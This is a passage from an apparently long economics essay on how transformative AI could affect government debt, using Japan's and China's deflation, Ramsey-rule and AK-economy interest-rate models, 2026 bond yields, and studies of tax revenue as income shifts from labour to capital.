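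The average rate on the debt fell from about 4 percent to about 1 percent, so Japan's government paid less interest in 2012 than in 1997 even though its debt was much larger. Investors who expected little or no inflation accepted low rates, unlike the British investors of 1917. Most of these investors were Japanese banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Bank of Japan also bought more and more bonds. The government also owned large financial assets. After subtracting loans and other financial claims, the IMF put net debt at only 34 percent of GDP in 1997, though it exceeded 130 percent by 2012.

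The Bank of Japan greatly increased its purchases of government bonds in 2013 to try to raise inflation to 2 percent, and eventually owned about half of them. It paid for them by creating deposits that commercial banks hold with it. This made the public sector's overall debt much shorter-term, because the central bank pays its current interest rate on those deposits, whatever the bonds pay. This cost almost nothing when the interest rate was zero, but with deposits of around ¥500 trillion, each extra percentage point costs the central bank about ¥5 trillion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP, and reduces the profits it can pass to the government.

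Japanese inflation rose above 2 percent in 2022, when energy prices jumped and the yen fell, and it stayed there for more than three years. The Bank of Japan ended its negative interest rate in March 2024. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) noted that Japanese bond yields were rising even before war in the Middle East pushed up yields elsewhere. The IMF also found that inflation, growth and smaller primary deficits were improving the outlook for Japan's debt. Japanese yields have since reached record highs, but most old government bonds still pay very little interest, while nominal GDP is growing again. The government will gradually lose this advantage as it replaces those bonds with new ones at today's rates.

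The reported debt ratio has fallen sharply, from 236 percent in 2024 (IMF, 2025) to a projected 204 percent in 2026 (IMF figures in Mappr's *Mapped*, 2026). Part of the fall must come from revised statistics, because inflation cannot explain all of it. Even with a balanced budget, nominal GDP would have to grow by 7.5 percent a year to produce such a fall, much faster than it has grown.

### China since 2023

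China comes closest to the combination that people expect from AI, fast growth in output with falling prices. Between 2023 and 2025 real GDP grew by about 5 percent a year, but nominal GDP grew by only a little over 4 percent. Yicai reported in *价格指数回正，中国经济现重要拐点* (2026) that the GDP deflator, the price index for everything the country produces, rose by 1.6 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, after falling for twelve quarters. In the third quarter, real growth was 4.5 percent and nominal growth was 6 percent, the fastest nominal growth since early 2022, according to Yu's *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%* (2026).

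Chinese factory output has grown much faster than consumer spending. In the first nine months of 2026, output rose by 14.3 percent in high-tech manufacturing and by 29.1 percent for industrial robots, while retail sales of goods grew by only 1.1 percent (Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026)). A long property slump had made households poorer and more cautious. Many manufacturers responded by exporting more and by cutting prices to keep their share of the home market.

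Prices can fall because costs fall or because demand falls. Suppose a factory makes batteries for $9 each and sells them for $10. If better technology lowers the cost to $7, the factory can cut its price to $8 and still earn $1 per battery. If customers stop buying and it cuts the price to $8 while the cost stays at $9, it loses $1 per battery. The inflation figures are the same in both cases, but in the second the factory will probably cut wages and investment, and it will pay no profit tax.

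Prices in China have fallen because of both rising productivity and weak demand. The country's battery and robot makers have become more efficient, but total industrial profits fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024. A productivity boom alone should have raised profits, or else raised wages enough for households to buy the extra output. Instead, the government had to borrow to support demand. The IMF put China's overall deficit at nearly 8 percent of GDP and expects debt to approach 127 percent of GDP by 2031.

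China's main debt problem is its primary deficit, not its interest costs. Ten-year Chinese government bonds yielded less than 2 percent in 2025, well below nominal growth. State-controlled banks hold many of the bonds, and limits on moving money abroad help keep rates low. But a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP, an average interest rate of 2.5 percent and nominal growth of 4 percent can run a primary deficit of only about 1.5 percent of GDP without raising its debt ratio, and China's primary deficit is at least four times as large.

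Falling prices have raised the ratio of public debt to GDP. If prices had risen by 2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with the same borrowing, nominal GDP would now be about 9 percent higher and the projected ratio for 2026 would be about 98 percent instead of 107. The recent rise also partly reflects accounting. Deficits of 8 percent of GDP would have taken the ratio from 88 percent in 2024 to about 96 percent in 2026, so the other 11 points probably come from changes in what the figures count, including hidden local government debts that officials have moved onto the books.

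The recovery in China's prices is still narrow. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported that consumer prices were 0.7 percent higher in October than a year before. Gasoline contributed 0.63 percentage points. Computers, phones, tablets and data storage contributed 0.26 points, because AI companies' demand has made components scarce. Without these two groups, consumer prices would have fallen by about 0.2 percent. So far AI is helping to end China's deflation rather than causing it. The credit-rating company Fitch warned in August that deflation could return unless domestic demand recovers (Anadolu Agency, *Fitch*).

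### Why the outcomes differed

Output growth explains little of the difference. Britain's output grew about three times as fast as Japan's, yet its debt ratio would have risen even with a primary surplus of 6 percent of GDP. China can borrow heavily without an immediate crisis because its nominal GDP kept growing through the deflation and interest rates stayed below its growth rate.

Interest rates could fall in Japan, as they could not in Britain before 1932. If Japan had paid Britain's average rate of 4.6 percent from 1997, its debt would have passed 300 percent of GDP by 2012, even with no more borrowing for other purposes. Japan could pay less because it had its own currency, which it had not promised to convert into gold, and because it refinanced old bonds as rates fell.

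Who owned the debt also affected governments' choices. Chamberlain could appeal to British investors' patriotism, and Japan and China have relied on domestic institutions that rarely sell in a panic. But in 1919 Britain owed about £1.3 billion to foreign governments, mainly the United States. When Britain left the gold standard, each dollar cost more pounds, so its dollar debts did not become easier to repay. Britain stopped paying its American war debt in June 1934.

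Leaving the gold standard brought quick results in the 1930s. American prices began to rise within months, and British interest rates fell within a year. Japan had no such constraint to remove, since it could create as much money as it wanted throughout its deflation. Even so, inflation there rose durably above 2 percent only after a worldwide jump in energy prices, almost a decade after the central bank began large asset purchases in 2013.

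## Interest rates when growth is very fast

Japan could carry a rising debt after 1997 because its interest rates fell along with its growth. Very fast growth might raise interest rates instead. If output grew by 10 percent a year and the government paid 11 percent interest, the debt ratio would rise slightly each year, about as fast as with 2 percent growth and 3 percent interest. A boom makes debt easier to carry only if growth rises by more than the interest rate. Once a government has refinanced its debt, expected inflation raises nominal growth and the nominal interest rate equally, so the comparison is simplest in real terms.

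### The Ramsey rule

Most models of growth and interest rates start from a formula that grew out of work by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928. People who lend money give up spending now in return for more spending later. They are impatient, so they want something extra for waiting. They also want compensation if they expect to be richer later, because an extra $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The formula adds the two:

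**r = ρ + γg**

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is the yearly rate of impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When consumption rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar becomes worth 1 percent less to them if γ is 1, and 2 percent less if γ is 2.

The rule comes from comparing what a lender gives up with what the loan returns. Lending $1 means consuming a dollar less today and receiving 1 + r dollars next year. Each of next year's dollars is worth less, by a factor of 1 + ρ because people are impatient and by a factor of (1 + g)^γ because they will be richer. The loss and the gain are equal when 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ, which is almost the same as the formula above when rates are small. At a lower interest rate, everyone would want to borrow against their higher future income.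 They cannot all borrow at once, so competition for loans would push the rate up.

With growth of 10 percent and ρ of 1 percent, the formula gives an interest rate of 11 percent if γ is 1 and 21 percent if γ is 2. Subtracting growth from both sides gives the interest-growth gap, ρ + (γ − 1)g. When γ is 1, the gap is always 1 point, so even explosive growth does not help lower the debt ratio. When γ is 2, the gap rises from 3 points at 2 percent growth to 11 points at 10 percent growth, so faster growth makes the debt much harder to sustain.

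The table starts from a debt ratio of 100 percent and assumes that growth is 10 percent, the primary balance is zero and new interest rates apply to all the debt immediately.

| Assumption | Real interest rate | Debt ratio after ten years | Primary balance that holds the ratio at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 21% | about 259% | surplus of 10.0% of GDP |
| γ = 1 | 11% | about 109% | surplus of 0.9% of GDP |
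| γ = 0.53 | 6.3% | about 71% | deficit of 3.4% of GDP |
| Safe rate of zero | 0% | about 39% | deficit of 9.1% of GDP |

All four governments preside over the same boom, in which output rises by 159 percent in ten years.

### Evidence from past growth forecasts

The value of 0.53 comes from *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), who argued that real interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI. They had in mind growth of 30 percent a year, which gives a rate of 31 percent if γ is 1. They added that fear of extinction would have a similar effect, since people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save. In the Ramsey rule, a yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ.

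A rise in interest rates would hurt a government's finances more if it came from fear of extinction than from fast growth, because there would be no boom to help pay for the debt. Suppose a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction raised the real rate from 2 to 4 percent while growth stayed at 2 percent. Debt of 100 percent of GDP would reach 121 percent in ten years. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas drew one path for a benign singularity, in which output per person shoots upward, and another for extinction, but gave neither much weight.

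Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation in up to 89 countries. They measured real rates both from inflation-linked bonds and by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, and adjusted both measures for default risk. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, averaging 0.53 across the tests. Some earlier studies had found little connection, which Chow and colleagues attributed to poor measures of expected inflation.

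They presented this as proof that growth raises interest rates, but for public debt the size of the effect matters as much as its direction. If rates rise by only half a point for each point of growth, a boom widens the government's margin, and the debt ratio in the table falls to 71 percent. The estimate could easily be too low, because errors in measuring expected growth make the relationship look weaker. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. The main tests left out cases in which forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a point between surveys, so applying the result to an increase of eight points means extrapolating far beyond the range tested.

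Uncertainty lowers the interest rate. People who do not know how the boom will affect them save more as a precaution, which subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth from the rate given by the rule. If γ is 2 and growth averages 10 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interest rate is 19 percent instead of 21. The rate falls below average growth only if the standard deviation is more than 23 points.

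### Borrowing long before rates rise

A government can protect itself by selling long-term bonds while rates are still low. In the harshest case in the table, the real interest rate is 21 percent, so with 2 percent inflation the nominal rate on new borrowing is about 23 percent. If all the government's old bonds pay 4 percent and none matures for at least twenty years, the debt ratio after ten years is about 71 percent instead of 259 percent.

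This protection wears off even before the bonds mature. With a primary balance of zero, the government has to borrow at 23 percent to pay the 4 percent interest on its old bonds. The debt-to-GDP ratio reaches its lowest point, about 70 percent, in the eighth year and is back above 100 percent by the eighteenth. Covering the old interest from taxes would prevent this and would take only 3.6 percent of GDP in the first year and 1.3 percent in the tenth.

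The United States has much less protection, since about two-thirds of its marketable debt matures within five years. With its mix of maturities, the ratio in the same scenario would reach 150 to 160 percent after ten years. Britain would do better because its bonds are longer.

Long-term borrowing currently costs the Treasury little more than short-term borrowing. On December 2, 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield was 0.21 percentage points above the two-year yield, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Thirty-year bonds have recently yielded about half a point more than two-year ones. If debt equals 100 percent of GDP, paying an extra half point on all of it costs 0.5 percent of GDP a year. That is a low price for protection against interest rates above 10 percent, although it would rise if the Treasury tried to replace trillions of dollars of short-term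 debt quickly.

However, ordinary long-term bonds are also the worst debt to owe when prices fall unexpectedly. If prices fell by 2 percent a year in the same boom, the government with only long bonds would end the decade with a ratio of 93 percent instead of 71. Long-term inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem. If the government owed all its old debt in these bonds at a real rate of 3 percent, it would end with a ratio of about 70 percent whether or not prices fell. Investors were asking for close to that rate in August, when the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent (Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026)).

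Lenders lose whatever the government saves by locking in low interest rates. If market rates jumped to 23 percent, a thirty-year bond paying 4 percent would be worth about 17 cents on the dollar. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold many of these bonds, and a government that had to rescue them would lose part of what it saved. A government can lock in low rates only if it expects transformative AI before bond investors do, because they will demand higher rates once they see the boom coming.

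### When machines can make more machines

The Ramsey rule describes the interest savers demand. Another argument starts from what borrowers can afford to pay. In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of workers to operate them is limited. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Suh, models an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks from people. Wages can stay high as long as enough tasks still need workers. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive work at a human level, machines can eventually do everything, so each additional machine adds as much output as the one before.

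Economists call this an AK economy, because output equals A, the yearly output of one unit of capital, times K, the amount of capital. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, gave the neutral rate in such an economy as:

**r* = A − δ**

The neutral rate, r*, is the real interest rate that keeps employment full and inflation steady. If a $100 machine produces $25 of output a year and loses $10 of its value to wear, a depreciation rate δ (delta) of 10 percent, its owner earns 15 percent a year. Leaving risk aside, nobody would lend to a government for less than that.

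Such an economy can grow very fast, but its growth rate cannot exceed its interest rate. If people invest a share s of all output, capital grows at sA − δ. With 80 percent of output going into new machines, capital grows at 20 − 10, or 10 percent a year. The gap between the interest rate and growth is A times the share of output that people consume, here 5 percentage points, so it disappears only if they consume nothing. At that gap, debt of 100 percent of GDP would reach 156 percent after ten years. In the Ramsey rule, these growth and interest rates correspond to a γ of 1.4.

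Korinek expects the prices of machine-made goods to keep falling while anything that needs a human touch stays scarce. The interest rate could then look fairly ordinary. If machines lost 10 percent of their value each year compared with the things people buy, a 15 percent return measured in machines would be only a 3.5 percent return measured in those things. The lower rate would not make the debt easier to sustain, because falling prices would shrink the income from making machines by the same proportion.

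Korinek sees two opposing pressures on the neutral rate before AGI arrives. Companies push it up by competing for funds to invest in AI, while workers who fear for their jobs push it down by saving more, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model of a slump.

### A race to own capital

Rates could rise long before growth does. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households know that AI may one day take over all human work and that the wages will then go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives. In the main version, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more of the AI labor. The total is fixed, so a household can only increase its share at the expense of others.

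Every household therefore saves heavily to increase its share of AI labor, but none gets ahead because the others do the same. Households at first save about 80 percent of output. So much saving would normally lower interest rates, and it does lower the return on machines. But bonds do not count toward a household's share of AI labor, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up some of that share and wants extra interest as compensation.

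Maresca ran the model with two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. One is by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the other, from the forecasting website Metaculus, puts more weight on the next few years. The table shows interest rates in the first year, when growth is still normal.

| | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
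|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race for wealth | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| AI labor in proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |

Without the race, only the long-term rate rises much, because lenders expect growth of 30 percent a year at some point in the next thirty years. With the race, short-term borrowing becomes expensive immediately. If a government paid 9.85 percent on all its debt for five years while the economy grew at the model's normal rate of 1.8 percent, its debt ratio would rise from 100 to 146 percent. At 16.34 percent interest, it would reach 195 percent. The burst of investment in the model would add some growth and make the increase smaller, but governments would still face their worst years before the boom started.

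Maresca called the savings rates "admittedly extreme". The assumption about bonds matters even more. If control of AI went to people with more wealth of any kind, a Treasury bond would help its owner gain control as much as a factory would, and lenders would not need the additional interest.

### How the safe rate could fall to zero

Maresca later built a model with the opposite result. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the paper's summary in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

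The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can own capital. In the earlier model, every household can buy machines and compete for a share of AI's income. In the later one, the gains go to households with risky assets such as shares, while workers without access to those assets expect to lose their wages. These workers can save only in safe bonds, and they want so many that the interest rate collapses. The Ramsey rule still holds, but g has to be consumption growth among the people who buy the bonds. If they expect to consume 1 percent less each year, and ρ and γ both equal 1, the interest rate is 1 − 1, or zero, however fast the rest of the economy is growing.

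This would be the best case for a government in the table of debt paths, with the debt ratio falling from 100 to 39 percent in ten years. Workers would also be most frightened in this scenario, so the government would probably face large demands for help.

It is doubtful that the gap between safe and risky returns could last. Shareholders who could borrow at close to zero and earn more than 20 percent would want to borrow enormous sums, and their borrowing would raise the safe rate. The gap would last only if something stopped them, such as limits on how much they can borrow or a real danger that their shares will become worthless. Poor households are also not the main buyers of government bonds. Foreign governments, banks and pension funds buy them too, and many workers own shares through their pensions.

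### Why cheap borrowing still has limits

If the interest rate on a government's debt (r) is below the economy's growth rate (g), the government can run a primary deficit forever without its debt ratio rising indefinitely. The ratio settles at the deficit, as a share of GDP, times (1 + g) / (g − r). With a zero interest rate and 10 percent growth, a permanent primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP leads to a debt ratio of 22 percent, and a deficit of 20 percent leads to a ratio of 220 percent.

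In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, pointed out that safe interest rates in the United States had usually been below the growth rate. He did not conclude that governments could borrow without limit. Savings that go into government bonds do not go into private investment, and interest rates rise as capital becomes scarcer. In an economy like the one in Maresca's later model, each $100 that savers moved from companies to the government could reduce income by more than $20 a year.

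Ricardo Reis, in *The Constraint on Public Debt when r < g but g < m* (2021), studied the case in which growth (g) lies between the safe interest rate (r) and the return on private capital (m). People accept a low return on government bonds in exchange for safety, which brings the government revenue much like a tax. This revenue is limited because people have less reason to hold the bonds at a low return as the government spends and borrows more.

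Reis also found that redistribution can reduce how much a government can borrow, which could make it harder to finance a basic income with cheap debt. In Maresca's later model, the safe rate is near zero because workers save for fear of losing their wages. If the government borrowed to guarantee them an income, they would have less need to save, and the interest rate would rise.

A government also cannot count on low interest rates lasting. Mehrotra and Sergeyev (2021), in *Debt Sustainability in a Low Interest Rate World*, treated growth as uncertain, so in their model debt can climb for years even if interest rates are below growth on average. With transformative AI, it is also uncertain which of these models is right. Suppose a government let its debt rise to 300 percent of GDP while it could borrow at zero interest, and the interest rate then jumped to 21 percent while growth stayed at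 10 percent. Once it had refinanced the debt, it would need a primary surplus of 30 percent of GDP to keep the debt-to-GDP ratio steady, which no country could manage.

### Bond yields in 2026

Real interest rates have risen this year but remain far below the levels in these models. The real yield on thirty-year US inflation-linked bonds averaged 2.62 percent in March, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Daily figures in Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) show that it rose from 2.43 percent on February 27 to 2.78 percent a month later. By August it was close to 3 percent, the highest in almost 25 years. The ten-year real yield reached 2.91 percent on December 2.

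Ordinary yields followed a similar path. The thirty-year Treasury yield rose from 4.632 percent on February 27 to 5.664 percent on October 5, then fell to 5.295 percent by November 23 (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). The Federal Reserve raised short-term rates in September for the first time since 2023, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), and the European Central Bank also raised rates that month. At the end of November, long-term yields were falling even though investors expected the Fed to raise rates again (Tiarsmith, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, 2026).

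Most explanations of the rise in yields have little to do with transformative growth. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributed it to fears that political turmoil would keep disrupting supplies and pushing up prices. But fear of inflation alone would raise nominal yields, not real ones, and Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real yields. Tipswatch attributed higher real yields mainly to the war in Iran, but also to heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Yields were at their lowest just before the war began, which supports the view that the war was important.

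Some of that corporate borrowing is for AI. Central bankers discussed AI investment at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok in October, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Martins Kazaks of the European Central Bank said that the whole world was competing for funds and that AI investment was one of the main reasons money had become more expensive. Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, said that AI investment was clearly adding to demand before it added to supply. The Bank of Japan has cited AI-related demand as one reason for its recent rate increases.

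None of these officials described rates like those in Chow's or Maresca's models. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the South African Reserve Bank, thought the neutral rate had risen but could not say by how much. Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, expected rates to be perhaps a little higher on average.

Even a small rate increase is expensive for governments that borrowed heavily when rates were near zero. With debt of 100 percent of GDP, half a percentage point eventually adds 0.5 percent of GDP a year to interest costs, and growth has not yet risen to offset this. 凤凰网 described France as especially exposed because it has a lot of debt and most AI investment is going to the United States and Asia. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said that "a heavy load of public debt" was making it harder for countries to maneuver, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent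 AI boom* (2026). She urged central banks to keep rates restrictive wherever inflation persists.

### Reading yields as a forecast of AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that the low thirty-year real interest rates at the time meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within thirty years or that investors were badly underestimating it. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

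Today's higher yields are harder to interpret. Suppose the real rate would be 2 percent for the next thirty years without transformative AI, but that with it, growth would jump to 10 percent after fifteen years and the real rate would rise to 11 percent. A bond with a single payment after thirty years would yield 6.4 percent if investors were sure of the boom. A yield of 3 percent would imply a 35 percent chance of the boom. But if the rate without transformative AI is 2.5 percent, the same yield implies a 19 percent chance, and if that rate is 3 percent, it implies zero. Central bankers do not know the neutral rate to within half a point, so under this model the yield rules out a near-certain boom but little else.

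The model may also be wrong about how people value future money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that growth "is not really one thing". In the Ramsey rule, growth raises interest rates only because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption might fail if AI kept inventing things worth buying. A rich person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price, and someone who expects AI to produce treatments for aging has a good reason to save for them. The assumption could also fail if people care mostly about how much they consume compared with others, since a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would not make anyone feel richer.

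A more direct test is how bonds react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although they should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of faster growth for everyone. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Thirty events is a small sample, and the results were weaker over longer periods and in one of the two main statistical tests.

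In a model with one typical household, the average decline in interest rates would mean that each AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that good news about AI would make people expect slower growth. Maresca's later model offers another explanation, in which news that benefits AI's owners can be bad for workers who save in bonds.

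Andrews and Farboodi also mentioned that AI progress might make Treasury bonds safer by improving the government's finances. That would support the hope that AI can rescue the budget, but the price of insurance against a US default mostly did not move around the releases, and it should have fallen if investors had become more confident of repayment. Long-term inflation expectations seemed to fall slightly after the releases that brought general AI closer, though the effect was barely significant and appeared only at the longest maturities. If the effect is real, some bond investors have begun to expect slightly lower inflation because of AI, which is still far from expecting prices to fall.

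## What happens to tax revenue when income moves from labor to capital

Fast growth helps a government carry its debt only if tax revenue grows as well. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, interest and rent, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, revenue will grow more slowly than the economy.

### How much revenue comes from wages

In the European Union, wages supply nearly half of the revenue from taxes on labor, capital and consumption. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in 2023 EU governments took 37.0 percent of labor income in taxes and social security contributions, and 19.6 percent of capital income in taxes. By its figures, labor taxes raised about 17.5 percent of GDP, capital taxes 8.5 percent and consumption taxes 10.5 percent.

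The US federal government depends on wages even more. Personal income taxes provide about half of its revenue and payroll taxes about a third, while the corporate income tax provides less than a tenth. Wages are roughly two-thirds of the income people report on their tax returns, so taxes on wages probably provide a little over 60 percent of federal revenue. By this rough arithmetic, federal taxes take about 22 percent of labor income and 10 percent of capital income. State and local property taxes narrow the gap somewhat.

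Capital income is taxed less than wages on average, even though the top rates are similar once corporate and shareholder taxes are combined. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, the top federal rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. If a company earns $100 and pays $21 in tax, and a rich shareholder then pays 23.8 percent of the remaining $79, the total tax is $39.80, slightly more than the $37 of income tax on $100 of wages taxed at the top rate. The average is lower for capital because much of it is held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments that pay little or no tax, and other investors owe nothing on a gain until they sell.

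Suppose a government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of national income and capital owners receive the rest, revenue is 18 + 8, or 26 percent of GDP. If the workers' share falls to 50 percent, revenue is 15 + 10, or 25 percent. Each 10-point fall in the labor share lowers revenue by 1 percent of GDP, and if wages disappeared, revenue would still be 20 percent of GDP.

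Whether a loss of that size raises the ratio of debt to GDP depends on nominal growth. If debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 4 percent, output grows by 6 percent a year and prices rise by 2 percent, the government can run a primary deficit of 3.8 percent of GDP without raising the ratio. If the primary budget was balanced to begin with, the labor share would have to fall by 38 points to produce a deficit that large. If prices instead fell by 2 percent a year, the government could not run a primary deficit without raising the ratio, so any fall in the labor share would raise it.

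### Automation in Europe's private and public sectors

Automation also changes what governments spend, because public services employ many people whose wages rise with everyone else's. Bastani and colleagues started from an identity for the primary deficit. With their tax rates for the EU, it is:

**b = E − 0.370 L − 0.196 (1 − L) − 0.196 (1 − E) − z**

In this equation, b is the deficit, E is spending on public services, L is the labor share, and z is all other taxes minus benefits and other spending. Each is a share of value added, which is GDP before taxes on products, or about 90 percent of GDP. The last 0.196 is the tax rate on private consumption, and it equals the tax rate on capital income by coincidence. A one-point fall in the labor share raises the deficit by 0.174 points, the difference between the tax rates on labor and capital income.

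The model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers administration, defense, education, health and social work. Machines already do about 54 percent of the tasks in the market sector and 22 percent in public services. In the main scenario, AI raises these shares by 5 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. Firms can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed world price, and every displaced worker finds another job.

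The result depends on whether governments keep providing the same quantity of services as the country gets richer, or increase it to what people would choose if they paid the full cost themselves.

| EU result in the main scenario | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Effect of the lower labor share on the deficit | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
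| Effect of public-service spending | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

When services follow demand, wages rise by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. Governments collect about 9 percent more from the two income taxes, but value added grows by more than 12 percent, so revenue falls as a share of value added. Higher wages also raise the cost of public services, but only by 1.5 percent, so almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the tax base.

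Holding services fixed improves the budget because the economy outgrows them. It would also mean no additional teaching or medical care while private consumption rose by 17 percent, which voters might not accept. In an intermediate case, public services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit.

Automating public services faster can widen the deficit. If machines take over 5 points of tasks in both sectors and public services expand with demand, the deficit rises by 0.92 points, compared with 0.83 if only the market sector automates. Competition in the market sector sets wages, so all the extra income from automating schools and hospitals goes to the owners of machines. People want more services as the economy grows, but the extra growth brings in little tax.

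### Foreign owners and differences between countries

The effect on the budget is much worse if foreign investors own all the machines that automation adds: the deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, whether services follow demand or stay fixed. The income from the new machines leaves the country, so the machines' owners pay no consumption tax there. They also pay no capital tax there if governments tax capital income where the owner lives. If governments taxed it where the machines operate, the deficit would rise by 0.8 points with services following demand and by 0.2 points with services fixed. This case matters for Europe because American companies own most of the leading AI systems.

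The tax gap between labor and capital explains most of the differences in how much the deficit rises across EU countries. In the main scenario with services following demand, the deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is 7 percentage points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where it is 29. Greece has the second-largest increase if all self-employment income is counted as capital income, but ranks twenty-third if two-thirds of it is counted as wages.

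Several of the model's assumptions may make the outlook seem better than it is. The model assumes that nobody becomes unemployed, so governments do not lose income tax or pay more benefits because of job losses. It also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. If the number of machines could not increase, wages would fall by 9 to 10 percent and output would hardly grow. The deficit would still rise if services followed demand, but by only 0.47 points.

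Other assumptions make the outlook seem worse. Bastani and colleagues assumed that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits followed prices or wages instead, the government would save 1.5 to 2 points of value added, more than the whole increase in the deficit. They also left out new kinds of work that AI might create, which would support the labor share. If AI makes workers more productive without replacing them, each sector's labor share stays the same and the tax base does not erode.

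The scenario's one-time gain of 12 percent is small by the standards of transformative AI, a little more than one year's growth at 10 percent. If wages disappeared and tax rates stayed the same, EU governments would lose revenue equal to about 9 percent of value added, but that case is far outside the range where the model applies.

### When machines do most of the work

In *Government size and automation*, Casas and Torres (2022) examined much more extensive automation, using average tax rates for OECD countries. As AI and robots spread in their model, tax revenue fell from 42 percent of output to 11 percent. Labor taxes and social security contributions dropped from about 25 percent of output to 3 percent, while capital taxes rose only from 2.7 to 3.3 percent. The version they published in 2024 reached the same general conclusion.

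Capital taxes raise little revenue in the model because machines wear out quickly, losing 20 percent of their value each year. The paper's numbers imply that $100 of machines earns about $23.40 a year, but $20 of that covers wear, and the 24 percent tax applies only to the remaining $3.40. The government collects 82 cents, or 3.5 percent of what the machines earn. Replacing machines also leaves less output for people to consume, so consumption tax revenue falls from 15 to 5 percent of output.

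The fall to 11 percent therefore partly reflects how output is measured. Output includes the machines that replace worn-out ones, which add nothing to anyone's income. If machines lost 10 percent of their value a year, the same tax would collect about 6 percent of their earnings. Even so, a tax base made up mostly of short-lived equipment would raise much less than wages do now. To keep revenue at 42 percent of output with the capital tax alone, the government would need a rate of about 77 percent.

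Revenue can also fall in absolute terms in this model. At low and moderate levels of automation, output barely grows and sometimes shrinks, while the government's share of it falls steadily.

### Whether growth can make up for the loss

In the United States, a July 2026 analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale found that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue modestly. In its fast scenario, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year while the labor share falls. Axios reported that federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?* put the gain at roughly half of what it would be if income did not shift from labor to capital.

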